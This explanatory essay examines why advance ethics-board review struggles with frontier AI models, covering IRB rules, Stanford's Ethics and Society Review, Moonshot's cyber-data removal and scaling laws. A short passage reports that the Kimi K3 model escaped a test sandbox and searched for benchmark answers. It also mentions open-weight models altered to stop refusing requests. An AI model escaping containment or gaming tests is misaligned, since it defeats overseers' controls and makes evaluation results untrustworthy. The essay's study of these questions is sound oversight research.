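# Limits of advance ethics review for AI capabilities that emerge unpredictably

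## What an ethics board approves, and why approval in advance may not be enough

An ethics board is a committee that judges the risks of researchers' written plans and must approve them before work begins. In the United States it is officially called an institutional review board (IRB), and elsewhere it is usually called a research ethics committee. This procedure, called advance review, grew out of medical experiments on people, where a plan can state which drug each volunteer will take and at what dose.

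Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are harder to describe beforehand. Developers often discover what a model can do only during training, during internal use, or after release. Ethicists, policy researchers and some employees of AI companies have argued that a single decision at the start cannot deal with the risks this creates. Some of them want reviewers to revisit a project at intervals or approve it in stages. The strength of their case depends on how much a plan reveals and on what a later review could still change.

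### The board and the protocol

Modern research ethics began as a response to abuses. *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, traces the history from the Nuremberg Code to the Belmont Report. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947 at the trial of Nazi experimenters. The Belmont Report of 1979 responded to scandals that included a 40-year study at Tuskegee in which US health officials withheld a cure from Black men with syphilis. The National Research Act of 1974 had already made board approval compulsory for human-subject research funded by the US health department, and the "Common Rule" of 1991 extended the requirement to federally funded human-subject research in general. British boards had started informally in the National Health Service around 1966.

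Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a US board has at least five members, among them a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project stay out of its review, except to answer questions. Outside experts may advise but not vote. The board can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. University officials can block an approved project, but they cannot authorize one without the board's approval.

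The protocol is the research plan that board members read. It describes what the researchers want to find out, what they will do to participants or ask of them, how they will recruit people and obtain consent, and how they will handle the data. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that applicants also assess the risks themselves and suggest ways to reduce them. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this assessment "testimony". Members check it, add any other dangers they can think of, and propose safeguards. Many boards first sort applications with a checklist. A study of children, or one that deceives its participants, goes to full review, while one or two members may clear a low-risk project.

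The board therefore starts from what the applicant knows. If the applicant is unaware of a danger, the members can rely only on their own experience to identify it.

### What the members must find

Section 46.111 of the US rules contains the criteria for approval. The members must find that:

- the procedures fit sound research design and expose subjects to no unnecessary risk;
- the remaining risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the anticipated benefits to them, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge that may result;
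- the selection of subjects is equitable;
- the researchers will seek informed consent from each subject or a legal representative, and document it, unless the rules allow a waiver;
- where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe;
- where appropriate, it protects subjects' privacy and the confidentiality of their data.

Studies of people who are open to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need additional safeguards.

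Boards use their own judgement to weigh risk against benefit, since the rules contain no formula for it, and their decisions differ. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2011 survey in which some boards approved projects without restriction while others restricted or rejected similar ones. But all boards weigh expected outcomes. The rules refer to "anticipated" benefits and to knowledge that "may reasonably be expected to result", and they require consent forms to describe "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A harm that nobody expects is therefore left out of the assessment, however bad it would be.

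The same criterion limits which expected harms a board may count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board "should not" consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, and the regulation's one example is effects on public policy. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, Margaret Levi of Stanford University reads this as a legal ban on considering the downstream consequences of research, though "should not" is weaker than a ban. A lawyer might also argue that the exclusion doesn't cover misuse of a released model, because a model is arguably more a product than a piece of knowledge. That argument would make little difference to approval, because the criteria concern risks to research subjects, and a stranger defrauded with the help of a released model was never a subject.

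In July 2026, the Justice Department's version of the rule, *Criteria for IRB approval of research* in the Code of Federal Regulations, still contained the exclusion. The US Department of Health and Human Services is considering changes to its own version, but the examples in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* point towards less review, with more exemptions for low-risk research and flexibility over trivial changes to a protocol.

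An ethics board can miss a foreseeable harm because its rules do not cover it. Researchers have used face recognition to guess people's sexual orientation and to identify members of the Uighur minority in China. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the boards that handled these projects did not ask how such systems might affect those groups. The projects passed because the pictures came from the internet, so the work did not count as research on human subjects. The danger could have been recognized from the titles alone, and monthly meetings under the same rules would not have helped. Levi and her colleagues proposed a separate "Ethics and Society Review", now in use at Stanford, in which researchers describe possible harms to society, and ways to reduce them, before they receive certain grants. This review considers a wider range of harms but still takes place at the start.

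### The life of a frontier model

A developer first chooses the training data, the size of the model (the number of numerical parameters that training will adjust), and how much computing power to use. A protocol could record all of these choices. In pre-training, the model then processes an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Any skill the model acquires at chemistry or translation is a by-product of learning to predict text, since nobody programs those skills in.

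In post-training, developers train the raw model further on selected examples, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can mark, so that it follows instructions, refuses some dangerous requests and can use tools such as a web browser. During this process they also run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. Developers can't run these tests until they have a model, so the results cannot appear in a protocol that a board reads before training.

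Internal deployment is use of the model inside the company, often for writing software and for research, before any release to outsiders. The developer may then release it to selected testers or customers, and later to everyone, through an app, a programming interface or open weights. Releasing open weights means publishing the model's parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. Not every model goes through all these stages, and some never leave the company.

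A model's abilities can also change after general release, because other people go on modifying it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways customers and users have made finished models more capable: training them further on specialised data, asking them to reason step by step, connecting them to a calculator or search engine, and building them into larger programs. The developer may not control who modifies the model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites.

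Ethics boards already face a small version of the problem in ordinary studies. The University of Washington warns in its guidance that adaptive AI, which keeps learning from new data, can bring risks "that may not be foreseeable at the outset of a study". In training slides from August 2026, Emory University (2026) traces possible risks from data collection through model training and retention to reuse, and gives the example of a chatbot that updates itself from its conversations with participants during the study. Emory adds that such features matter to the board only when they create a new risk to participants beyond those it traditionally reviews.

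Most frontier training never goes before an ethics board, because private companies pay for it and it seldom involves human subjects in the legal sense (living people with whom an investigator interacts or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses). The issue is therefore whether this form of review would work for frontier models if someone used it.

### Where the objection comes from

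The Ada Lovelace Institute identified the timing of review as one of six challenges facing ethics boards. Boards assess AI projects before the research takes place, but many harms become evident only later, and a single committee will struggle to predict bias or misuse by others. The institute found that boards typically have no further checks to make once a project is approved. It recommended that they experiment with reviewing high-risk projects at several stages.

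The report drew on a literature review, a series of workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and eight expert interviews. Its findings are informed opinion, as the institute did not count the harms that boards had missed. It looked only at the UK, Europe and the United States, and acknowledged that it could not easily verify companies' accounts of their own review. The examples under the fifth challenge also differ from the worry about frontier models. They include skewed training data, data of unknown origin, badly paid data labellers and the energy that large models consume. A board with more time, more expertise or a wider remit could have foreseen many of these from the protocol. The report is therefore good evidence that boards miss problems, but it gives less support to the claim that those problems were unforeseeable.

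Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues (2021) asked in *Governing AI-driven health research* whether the American model of ethics review was suited to health research that uses AI. Boards review only what counts as "research", and Phoebe Friesen told Relias Media that one of the paper's recommendations was to let risk and uncertainty decide what goes to review. For frontier models that would be a large change. A training run with no human subjects would qualify for review because its results are uncertain, the same reason it can pass a test of foreseeable harm to participants. Friesen said that regulators would have to make the change because individual boards cannot. She also criticized the boards that technology companies had begun to set up, describing many of them as advisory, internal and hidden from public view.

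The claim about AI capabilities themselves arose separately, in debates over regulation. Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the name "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" to the possibility that dangerous abilities arise without warning and that developers fail to detect them. They noted that a model's overall error on its training task tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power, parameters and data, yet particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had appeared suddenly in larger models. Other researchers disputed this reading, as the group acknowledged. They also pointed out that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, and that users keep finding abilities and faults that its developer missed. Years after the first release of GPT-3, an OpenAI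 language model, a user discovered a string of letters that made it malfunction.

Even if critics of sudden emergence are right, the other grounds for doubting advance approval still hold. If every ability improved smoothly and predictably with scale, there would still be too many possible tasks to test, and users would still attach new tools.

The 2023 paper's remedy was oversight at every stage of a model's life: risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, and fresh assessments when new information came in after release. The paper proposed this as a task for regulators, perhaps with licences, and did not discuss extending the work of ethics boards. It still saw a use for assessment in advance, and suggested that the stricter standards frontier models might need could include a risk assessment before training begins.

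### The argument in steps

Applied to ethics boards, the objection runs as follows.

1. A board grants approval on the basis of risks that its members can read from the plan.
2. No plan, however detailed, lets its readers see some of the serious capabilities and harms of frontier models.
3. Approval in advance brings with it no later decision at which anyone would catch them.

Therefore approval in advance is not enough.

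Advance approval is enough only if it catches serious dangers before they do damage. By that standard, the conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each premise needs some care.

The premise about how boards decide closely matches the US criteria, but members who cannot predict what will go wrong may still recognize that something could. They can then require monitoring or approve only a small study. Such measures can protect against problems that the plan doesn't name, so the more a board relies on them, the less it matters that it could not foresee the details.

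The hardest part to establish is that no competent reader of the research plan could have foreseen a danger, and not just that the reviewers failed to. If they missed something they could have foreseen, the remedy is better reviewers, more time or a broader remit, and review can still happen in advance. Only dangers that were impossible, or nearly impossible, to foresee from the plan are a reason to decide later. A single serious example would be enough to show that such a reason exists, but whether it would justify rebuilding the system of review depends on how common and how grave such cases are.

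A one-time approval does not include a later decision by someone independent of the people doing the work. Many boards make no such decision in practice, although the US system requires yearly renewal for some studies and lets boards suspend research after unexpected serious harm. AI developers also make later decisions when they choose whether to release a model, but they are not independent of the work.

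Changing the schedule of review may not be enough either. Continuing review means reviewing work already under way, at fixed intervals or when researchers report something unexpected. In staged review, each step of a project needs its own approval, which depends on what the previous step showed. Both add the later decision that advance approval lacks, but a later review prevents harm only if the danger is visible by then and the reviewers recognise it. Meeting more often would not give a committee the ability to evaluate a system if it lacked that ability to begin with. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a study of health research committees in Tanzania, the head of one committee's secretariat said that staff could check whether forms were complete but that evaluating an algorithm for fairness or bias was "beyond our capacity".

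The reviewers must also have the authority to stop the work, which a purely advisory company board lacks. Stopping must also still have an effect. Once strangers had copied LLaMA's parameters, for example, neither Meta nor any board could retrieve the copies.

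## What reviewers can foresee from a written plan

Review boards can predict some harms from a written plan much more easily than others. If the plan says a developer will train a model on hospital records, anyone reading it can see a threat to patients' privacy, but they can't tell how good the finished model will be at breaking into computers. Advance review can do more about frontier models if most of the serious harms are, like the privacy threat, predictable from the plan.

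### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Later writers added a third category, ignorance. A review board faces risk when its members know the possible outcomes and the odds of each. It faces uncertainty when they know the possible outcomes but not the odds, and ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes.

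Drug trials come closest to pure risk. Suppose that in earlier studies 2% of patients who took a drug developed a rash and 0.1% had a dangerous allergic reaction. In a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 volunteers, reviewers can expect about 20 rashes and one dangerous reaction. To compare this plan with another, they can multiply the probability of each harm by its severity and add up the results.

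A board reviewing a coding model could foresee that criminals might use the model to break into company networks. The board could not estimate the probability, because that depends on the criminals, on rival models and on how fast companies fix their software. But it could still ask how bad the worst outcome would be and how much it would cost to prevent.

Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Hardly anyone reviewing GPT-3 in advance would have listed the string of letters that made it malfunction. Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't make the risk calculable, since nobody can say how likely or how harmful "something else" is. Monitoring and small first steps can still help. The first lesson in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) was that governments should respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. The second was that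 they should provide long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

Medical ethics boards also review studies without being certain of their effects. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) point out that the harms and benefits in any application are "only probabilistic predictions", and that researchers may discover new risks once a study is under way. If imperfect prediction were enough to discredit advance review, it would discredit the review of drug trials too. The objection to advance review of frontier models therefore has to be that a much larger share of their danger falls under uncertainty and ignorance.

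### Unforeseen by whom, and in how much detail

When people say after an accident that nobody saw it coming, they may mean that the board missed the danger or that no one could have spotted it. Giving the same plan to other readers can help show which. If any of them names the danger, the board could have caught it too; otherwise it was probably hard to foresee, though someone else might have known.

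In Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a faculty panel reads AI grant proposals for possible harms to society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, looked at 35 proposals for small grants. The applicants had already described the risks they saw, yet on 26 of the proposals the panellists raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This suggests that a plan can reveal a good deal that its writers overlook, though the evaluation covered only the first year, which was too early to tell how many of these issues would turn into harms. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme also had applicants fill in a checklist of ethical issues, and at least two outside experts read each proposal that went on to full screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

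Some harms happen even though someone foresaw them. In most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, there were early warnings but nobody took preventive action. The second volume, from 2013, also concludes that the capacity to foresee and forestall disasters appears limited, especially when powerful economic and political interests oppose action. A second review does little good if the people in charge have already heard the warning and decided not to act on it.

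People who get better at writing software also tend to get better at spotting mistakes in it, so reviewers could have predicted long ago that coding models would learn to find security flaws. But they could not have told from a protocol which model would become dangerous, or how dangerous. Predicting the kind of harm is enough to justify a test. To decide whether a particular model should go ahead, a board also needs a rough idea of when the dangerous capability will appear and how strong it will be. These are harder to forecast for a single skill than for a model's overall error.

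Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. A review board may have heard thirty warnings about a project, with no good way to rank them. After one comes true, people forget the other twenty-nine, and the board looks negligent. Hindsight also makes vague forecasts seem more specific than they were. Someone who said in 2020 that language models might help hackers can seem, six years later, to have predicted how well a particular model would do it.

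Collections of past disasters have the same weakness, because they start from harms that happened and work back to the people who warned of them. The European Environment Agency acknowledged such a gap in its 2001 volume. In 2013 it added an analysis of false alarms, cases in which governments regulated as a precaution against a danger that later proved unreal.

Dawson and colleagues propose that researchers and reviewers look back when a study ends and compare the harms that arose with the ones they had predicted. Hindsight will distort that comparison unless the predictions were written down in some detail beforehand, and a protocol is a good place to do that. A board could ask a developer to state what score it expects its model to reach on a hacking test, by what date, and how confident it is. If the forecast turns out badly wrong, the board will know to trust the developer's next one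 less.

### Five classes of harm

AI harms fall into five rough classes, based on how early a reviewer could see them. One incident can belong to two classes.

Reviewers can foresee some harms from a written plan, most obviously those that come from biased or private data. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took an image-labelling dataset offline and apologized because it contained slurs. A search of the labels would have found the slurs before anyone trained a model on the data.

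Reviewers can sometimes predict learned behaviour too, if the plan is specific enough. One of the larger Stanford proposals was for an AI tutor, and the panel worried that if the system learned to maximize pupils' long-term engagement, it might focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. The panellists could foresee this before any model existed because the plan named a goal and a group of users. The Partnership on AI similarly says that reviewers can think through the uses of a system that predicts people's social or economic behaviour, but that a new mathematical technique for training models has too many possible uses to go through. A general-purpose model is closer to the training technique, because it learns to predict text for no single purpose.

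Reviewers can foresee that models will become skilled at finding software flaws, but not when. In 2026 British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attack a simulated corporate network. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. A reviewer could have expected a strong coding model to complete some of the steps, but could not have predicted from the protocol that it would reach step 17.

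Other behaviour becomes visible only in the trained model. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) describes how K3 got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, and reached the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that it searched for the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of ability. It did no direct harm. Reviewers might have guessed that some model would cheat like this, but nobody could learn from K3's protocol that K3 would do it. The escape was easier to prevent, because it happened through a mistake in how people had configured the sandbox, which an inspection could have found with no model present.

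Some harms appear only in wide use. Microsoft suspended its Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its launch in 2016, after it picked up abusive language from users. A few testers would have struggled to reproduce what so many users did, although the Partnership on AI thinks more thorough planning might have prevented or lessened some incidents of this sort.

The last class depends on what other people later do with the model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a US military academy's journal on terrorism, reports on a pilot test that compared major models' willingness and ability to help terrorists. The test found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which are copies altered to stop refusing requests. Other people can undo a developer's safety training even if the developer described it in full and carried it out faithfully.

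A board could do something about every class:

| Harm | What the board could ask | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Readable from the plan | Where does the data come from, whom does it leave out, and did people agree to its use? | A search of the data before training, and removal of harmful or private material |
| Foreseeable in kind but not in date | What score does the developer expect on a test of this skill, and when? | Repeated tests during training, with a score at which work pauses |
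| Visible only in the trained model | How will testers contain the model and record what it does? | An attempt by outsiders to break the containment before the model goes in |
| Visible only in wide use | Who will use the model, and what might they do that testers would not? | A small first release, a channel for complaints, and a named person who can withdraw the model |
| Dependent on what other people later do | Who will be able to copy or alter the model, and what would it cost a rival to build one like it? | Tests on a copy that no longer refuses requests, and a separate decision about open weights |

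The board can have researchers fix problems with biased or private data before training starts. Most of the other requirements postpone a decision until there are results to examine. A pause at a certain score, for example, is useful only if somebody then decides whether to resume. Advance review can therefore deal with many harms that the board can't foresee in detail, but largely by arranging for later review.

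### The case for deciding early

Early review happens while choices are still easy to change. Bernstein and colleagues wanted their panel to see projects before researchers had settled on data, models and methods of evaluation. One Stanford researcher told them that the panel's comments on data collection might have changed the project, but the data had already been collected. The problem is worse for someone training a large model, because deleting a document from the training set afterwards does not remove what the model learned from it. The developer has to train again or try to suppress the knowledge.

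Changes are also harder to make after training because the company has already paid for it. A board that refuses permission then is asking the company to shelve a finished product rather than a plan. The Partnership on AI warns that teams that miss a risk early may have to withdraw or redirect their work later, which is likely to be more difficult.

Applicants may also behave differently because they know someone will read the plan. An engineer at Stanford described a team spending two hours thinking up bad uses of its own technology so that it wouldn't embarrass itself in front of the panel. Dawson and colleagues criticize advance review, which they think has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, but they accept that it arguably gives researchers a reason to take ethics more seriously when writing their protocols.

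Training itself can cause harm, as when a developer uses people's private records without permission. A review after training comes too late to prevent this kind of harm, so continuing review cannot replace an early decision.

### Early review at Stanford

The Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 and is one of the few early reviews of AI research that anyone has evaluated. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI withholds grant money until the review is complete. Applicants write a statement of at least a page on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began requiring applicants to explain how they will reduce the risks.

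The funding programme first selects proposals on merit. At least two panellists from different fields then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult cases. The panel can ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants.

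In the 35 small proposals, applicants wrote most often about whether their data and participants were representative. Panellists most often raised harms to particular groups, then the involvement of affected people and dual use (the harmful use of well-intended technology). Stanford HAI reports that bias later came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequalities in 60%.

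In one case, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realized, with the help of examples in the application form, that their tool could help someone design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and came back to the panel for more help.

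The concerns that Stanford's reviewers raised in the first year were mostly harms visible in the plan or misuse that a reader could imagine. Bernstein and colleagues sorted these concerns into 14 themes, and none of the named themes covers abilities that a model might acquire without anyone intending it. That may only reflect the kind of project under review, since most were tools for a definite purpose. Stanford HAI says that reviewers found it more productive to examine a technology in its context of use than on its own, but a frontier model has no single context. The Stanford record is therefore encouraging about early review of applied AI research, but it is little evidence of whether the same panel could have anticipated what a frontier model would learn.

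The organizers surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants about what the review had changed. Researchers from 23 projects replied, and 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share among similar researchers might be well under half or over three quarters. All the respondents were willing to submit to the review again (interval 87% to 100%), but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

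In follow-up interviews with 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, and one was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another six were too early in their work to name any changes but expected some.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. They had not measured anyone's attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied for the grants because of the ethics review, so the respondents may have been unusually sympathetic. The survey also measured opinions about the process, and nobody measured whether the review prevented harm. That would require following similar projects with and without review, probably for years, and even then serious harms might be too rare to show a difference. The evaluation does support the claim that reviewers can improve a plan at this stage and that researchers will tolerate the review.

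### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Changing a plan helps only if the change controls what the model later does. Moonshot tested this in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the scored practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and did not want an open model to extend what AI can do in a cyberattack.

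The company had also trained a version without the removal, so it could measure the difference. Maier (2026) describes the test in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model receives a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux operating system. It succeeds if it can make the program run arbitrary code within three attempts. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin.

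The K3.1 version with the removal failed twice as often as the version without it (19% versus 9.5%). The effect looks much smaller when K3.1 is compared with its predecessor. Hacking skill still rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next, compared with 57 points without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase.

Moonshot's figures don't show where the rest came from. K3.1 Pro had much more post-training than K3, and some security material may have survived in what K3 had already learned. The most likely source is general programming ability. Exploiting a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and trying again, and ordinary programming requires the same skills. Moonshot deliberately kept those skills because customers want them. A board could have insisted on removing more, but at some point that would have made the model worse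 at programming. Removal might work better against a skill that depends on a few specialized facts, which a developer can leave out without damaging much else.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the expensive first stage of training was over before the company decided what to remove from the training mix. By Maier's account, Moonshot noticed that hacking skill rose steadily as it increased post-training, traced the rise to security material in the data and security exercises among the practice tasks, and then removed both. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though the inclusion of security exercises weakens that conclusion. Whether or not the training was deliberate, Moonshot learned what to remove by observing a model during training.

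Suppose an ethics board had read a protocol that promised to leave cyberattack material out of a model's training data. Its members could have predicted that the model would be worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been, but not how much worse. They might easily have taken the promise to mean that the model would be bad at hacking, although leaving out the material doesn't cap the model's ability. To set a cap, they would have had to name a maximum score on a hacking test and have someone run the test before the weights became public.

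Moonshot's own standard would have been difficult to write into a protocol, because it depends on what other companies have released. Maier reports that Moonshot considers the release acceptable partly because K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, above the released K3.1 Pro and below the version with nothing removed. Reviewers who approve a plan before training cannot know which models will be on the market when the work is finished.

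Moonshot still had good reason to intervene in the training data. Teaching a model to refuse is a weak defence when anyone can download the weights and remove the refusals, and NIST reports that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during the government tests. Adding a skill the model never learned is harder than removing refusals, though someone with enough computing power could train a copy on the missing material. According to Baptista, Moonshot also argues that open models help more organizations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A board would have had to weigh this benefit too, which comes from the same skill as the danger.

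## How far a model's capabilities can be predicted before training

Before a large training run, developers can use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller models, to forecast quite accurately how well the finished model will predict text. These formulas are a poor guide to whether the model will be able to translate Farsi or break into a company's network, and an ethics board would mostly want to know about abilities of that kind.

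### What scaling laws predict

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The prediction error that scaling laws describe is the average loss over a large body of text.

In a simple version of the scaling law, the loss of a model with N parameters is (N/c)^α. Engineers find the constants c and α by training small models. Because α is negative, the loss falls as N grows. If α were −0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about 21%. Similar formulas relate loss to the amount of training data and computing power. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Rosenfeld and colleagues discovered the pattern for parameters and data in 2020, and Kaplan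 and colleagues named it soon afterwards. It has held over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

A forecast of average loss leaves out most of what a review board would ask about, because ordinary tokens dominate the average. Suppose one token in a million depends on knowing how to exploit a certain kind of software flaw. If a model masters the skill and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, the average loss drops by 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a graph.

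Researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks from loss, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small changes in experimental setup could change the trend completely. The 39% figure describes only the tasks in the data, so it isn't the chance of forecasting a dangerous skill. But given this finding, a review board should not accept a smooth loss curve as evidence that a developer can predict individual abilities.

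Forecasts work better when less changes between the small models and the large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks ability closely as long as developers keep the pre-training data the same, even if they change the model's size or design. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that under controlled conditions, accuracy on tasks often follows a simple power law in computing power, but post-training then produces large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing power. A protocol for a larger copy of an existing model could therefore include a fairly good forecast. But frontier developers rarely change only a model's size, because new data and new post-training methods are among the main ways they improve their models.

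### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the best-known argument that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it. They listed dozens of examples. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, quote figures for one of them, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

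Experts have also made the opposite mistake, doubting an ability that larger models later gained. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a sentence. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training method might be the reason. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad design with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. GPT-3's developers misjudged what a larger model could do even though they knew far more about their own model than any review board would learn from a protocol.

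In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that researchers had produced many of the jumps themselves by the way they marked the answers. A test may give a point only if the whole answer is right. To get a ten-digit answer right, a model has to get ten digits right in a row. If it gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

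| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As a model's accuracy on each step of a multi-step task rises steadily from 80% to 99%, it goes from failing the whole task nearly every time to completing it nearly every time. If researchers test only a few model sizes, this improvement looks like a sudden leap.

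Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing addition and multiplication. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance. In a collection of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The team also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it, by setting a strict enough pass mark.

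Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged limits to their reply. Their formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is only approximately true. They also could not query some of the models with claimed emergent abilities, because those models were private. They argued that some reported emergent abilities were probably artefacts of measurement, but did not claim that language models can't have such abilities.

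The reply helps a forecaster only if someone has estimated p, the success rate on each step, in advance and for the right task. To do this, researchers split the task into steps, test small models on each step and extend the trend to the size of the planned model. Small errors in p produce large errors in the predicted success rate for the whole task. If a forecaster expects p to be 90%, give or take five points, the predicted success rate on a ten-step task ranges from about 20% to 60%, and the review board has to work with that range. For a dangerous task that no model has yet managed, there may be no agreed list of steps to measure.

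Wei and colleagues had already looked at the loss on the correct answers, as well as the test scores, for six emergent tasks. The loss was improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance, so there was progress that the scores didn't show. But they concluded that this did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply.

A board would still want to know the success rate, because the harm usually depends on it. A hacking model that completes nine of ten steps may leave a company's files untouched. A rising p is useful as an early warning, but the board also has to consider how many attempts people can make. At a success rate of 11%, someone who could make twenty independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A model can therefore be dangerous well before it becomes reliable if attempts are easy to make and failures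 go unnoticed.

### Same plan, different abilities

Better measurement would not remove all of the uncertainty, because two models trained from the same plan can end up with different skills. Training starts from random parameter values and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they rarely find out what skills another seed would have produced.

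In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds to add long numbers. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models could handle the longer numbers and others mostly could not, with few in between. The share that succeeded grew gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily see a sudden leap because one run happened to fail and the next happened to succeed.

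The team then worked with Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. Training these from scratch hundreds of times would have been too expensive, so the researchers reset each model's last layers to random values and continued training it on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every copy of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the others scored at or above 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached that level at only 10%.

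The split between models that acquired the skill and models that didn't was still present, and statistically significant, when the researchers measured loss instead of using all-or-nothing marking. On these tasks, each model either gets the skill or doesn't, but the probability of getting it changes smoothly with model size. This differs from Schaeffer's argument, which might lead one to expect better metrics to smooth everything out, and from Wei's graphs, which suggest that the ability arrives at a fixed size.

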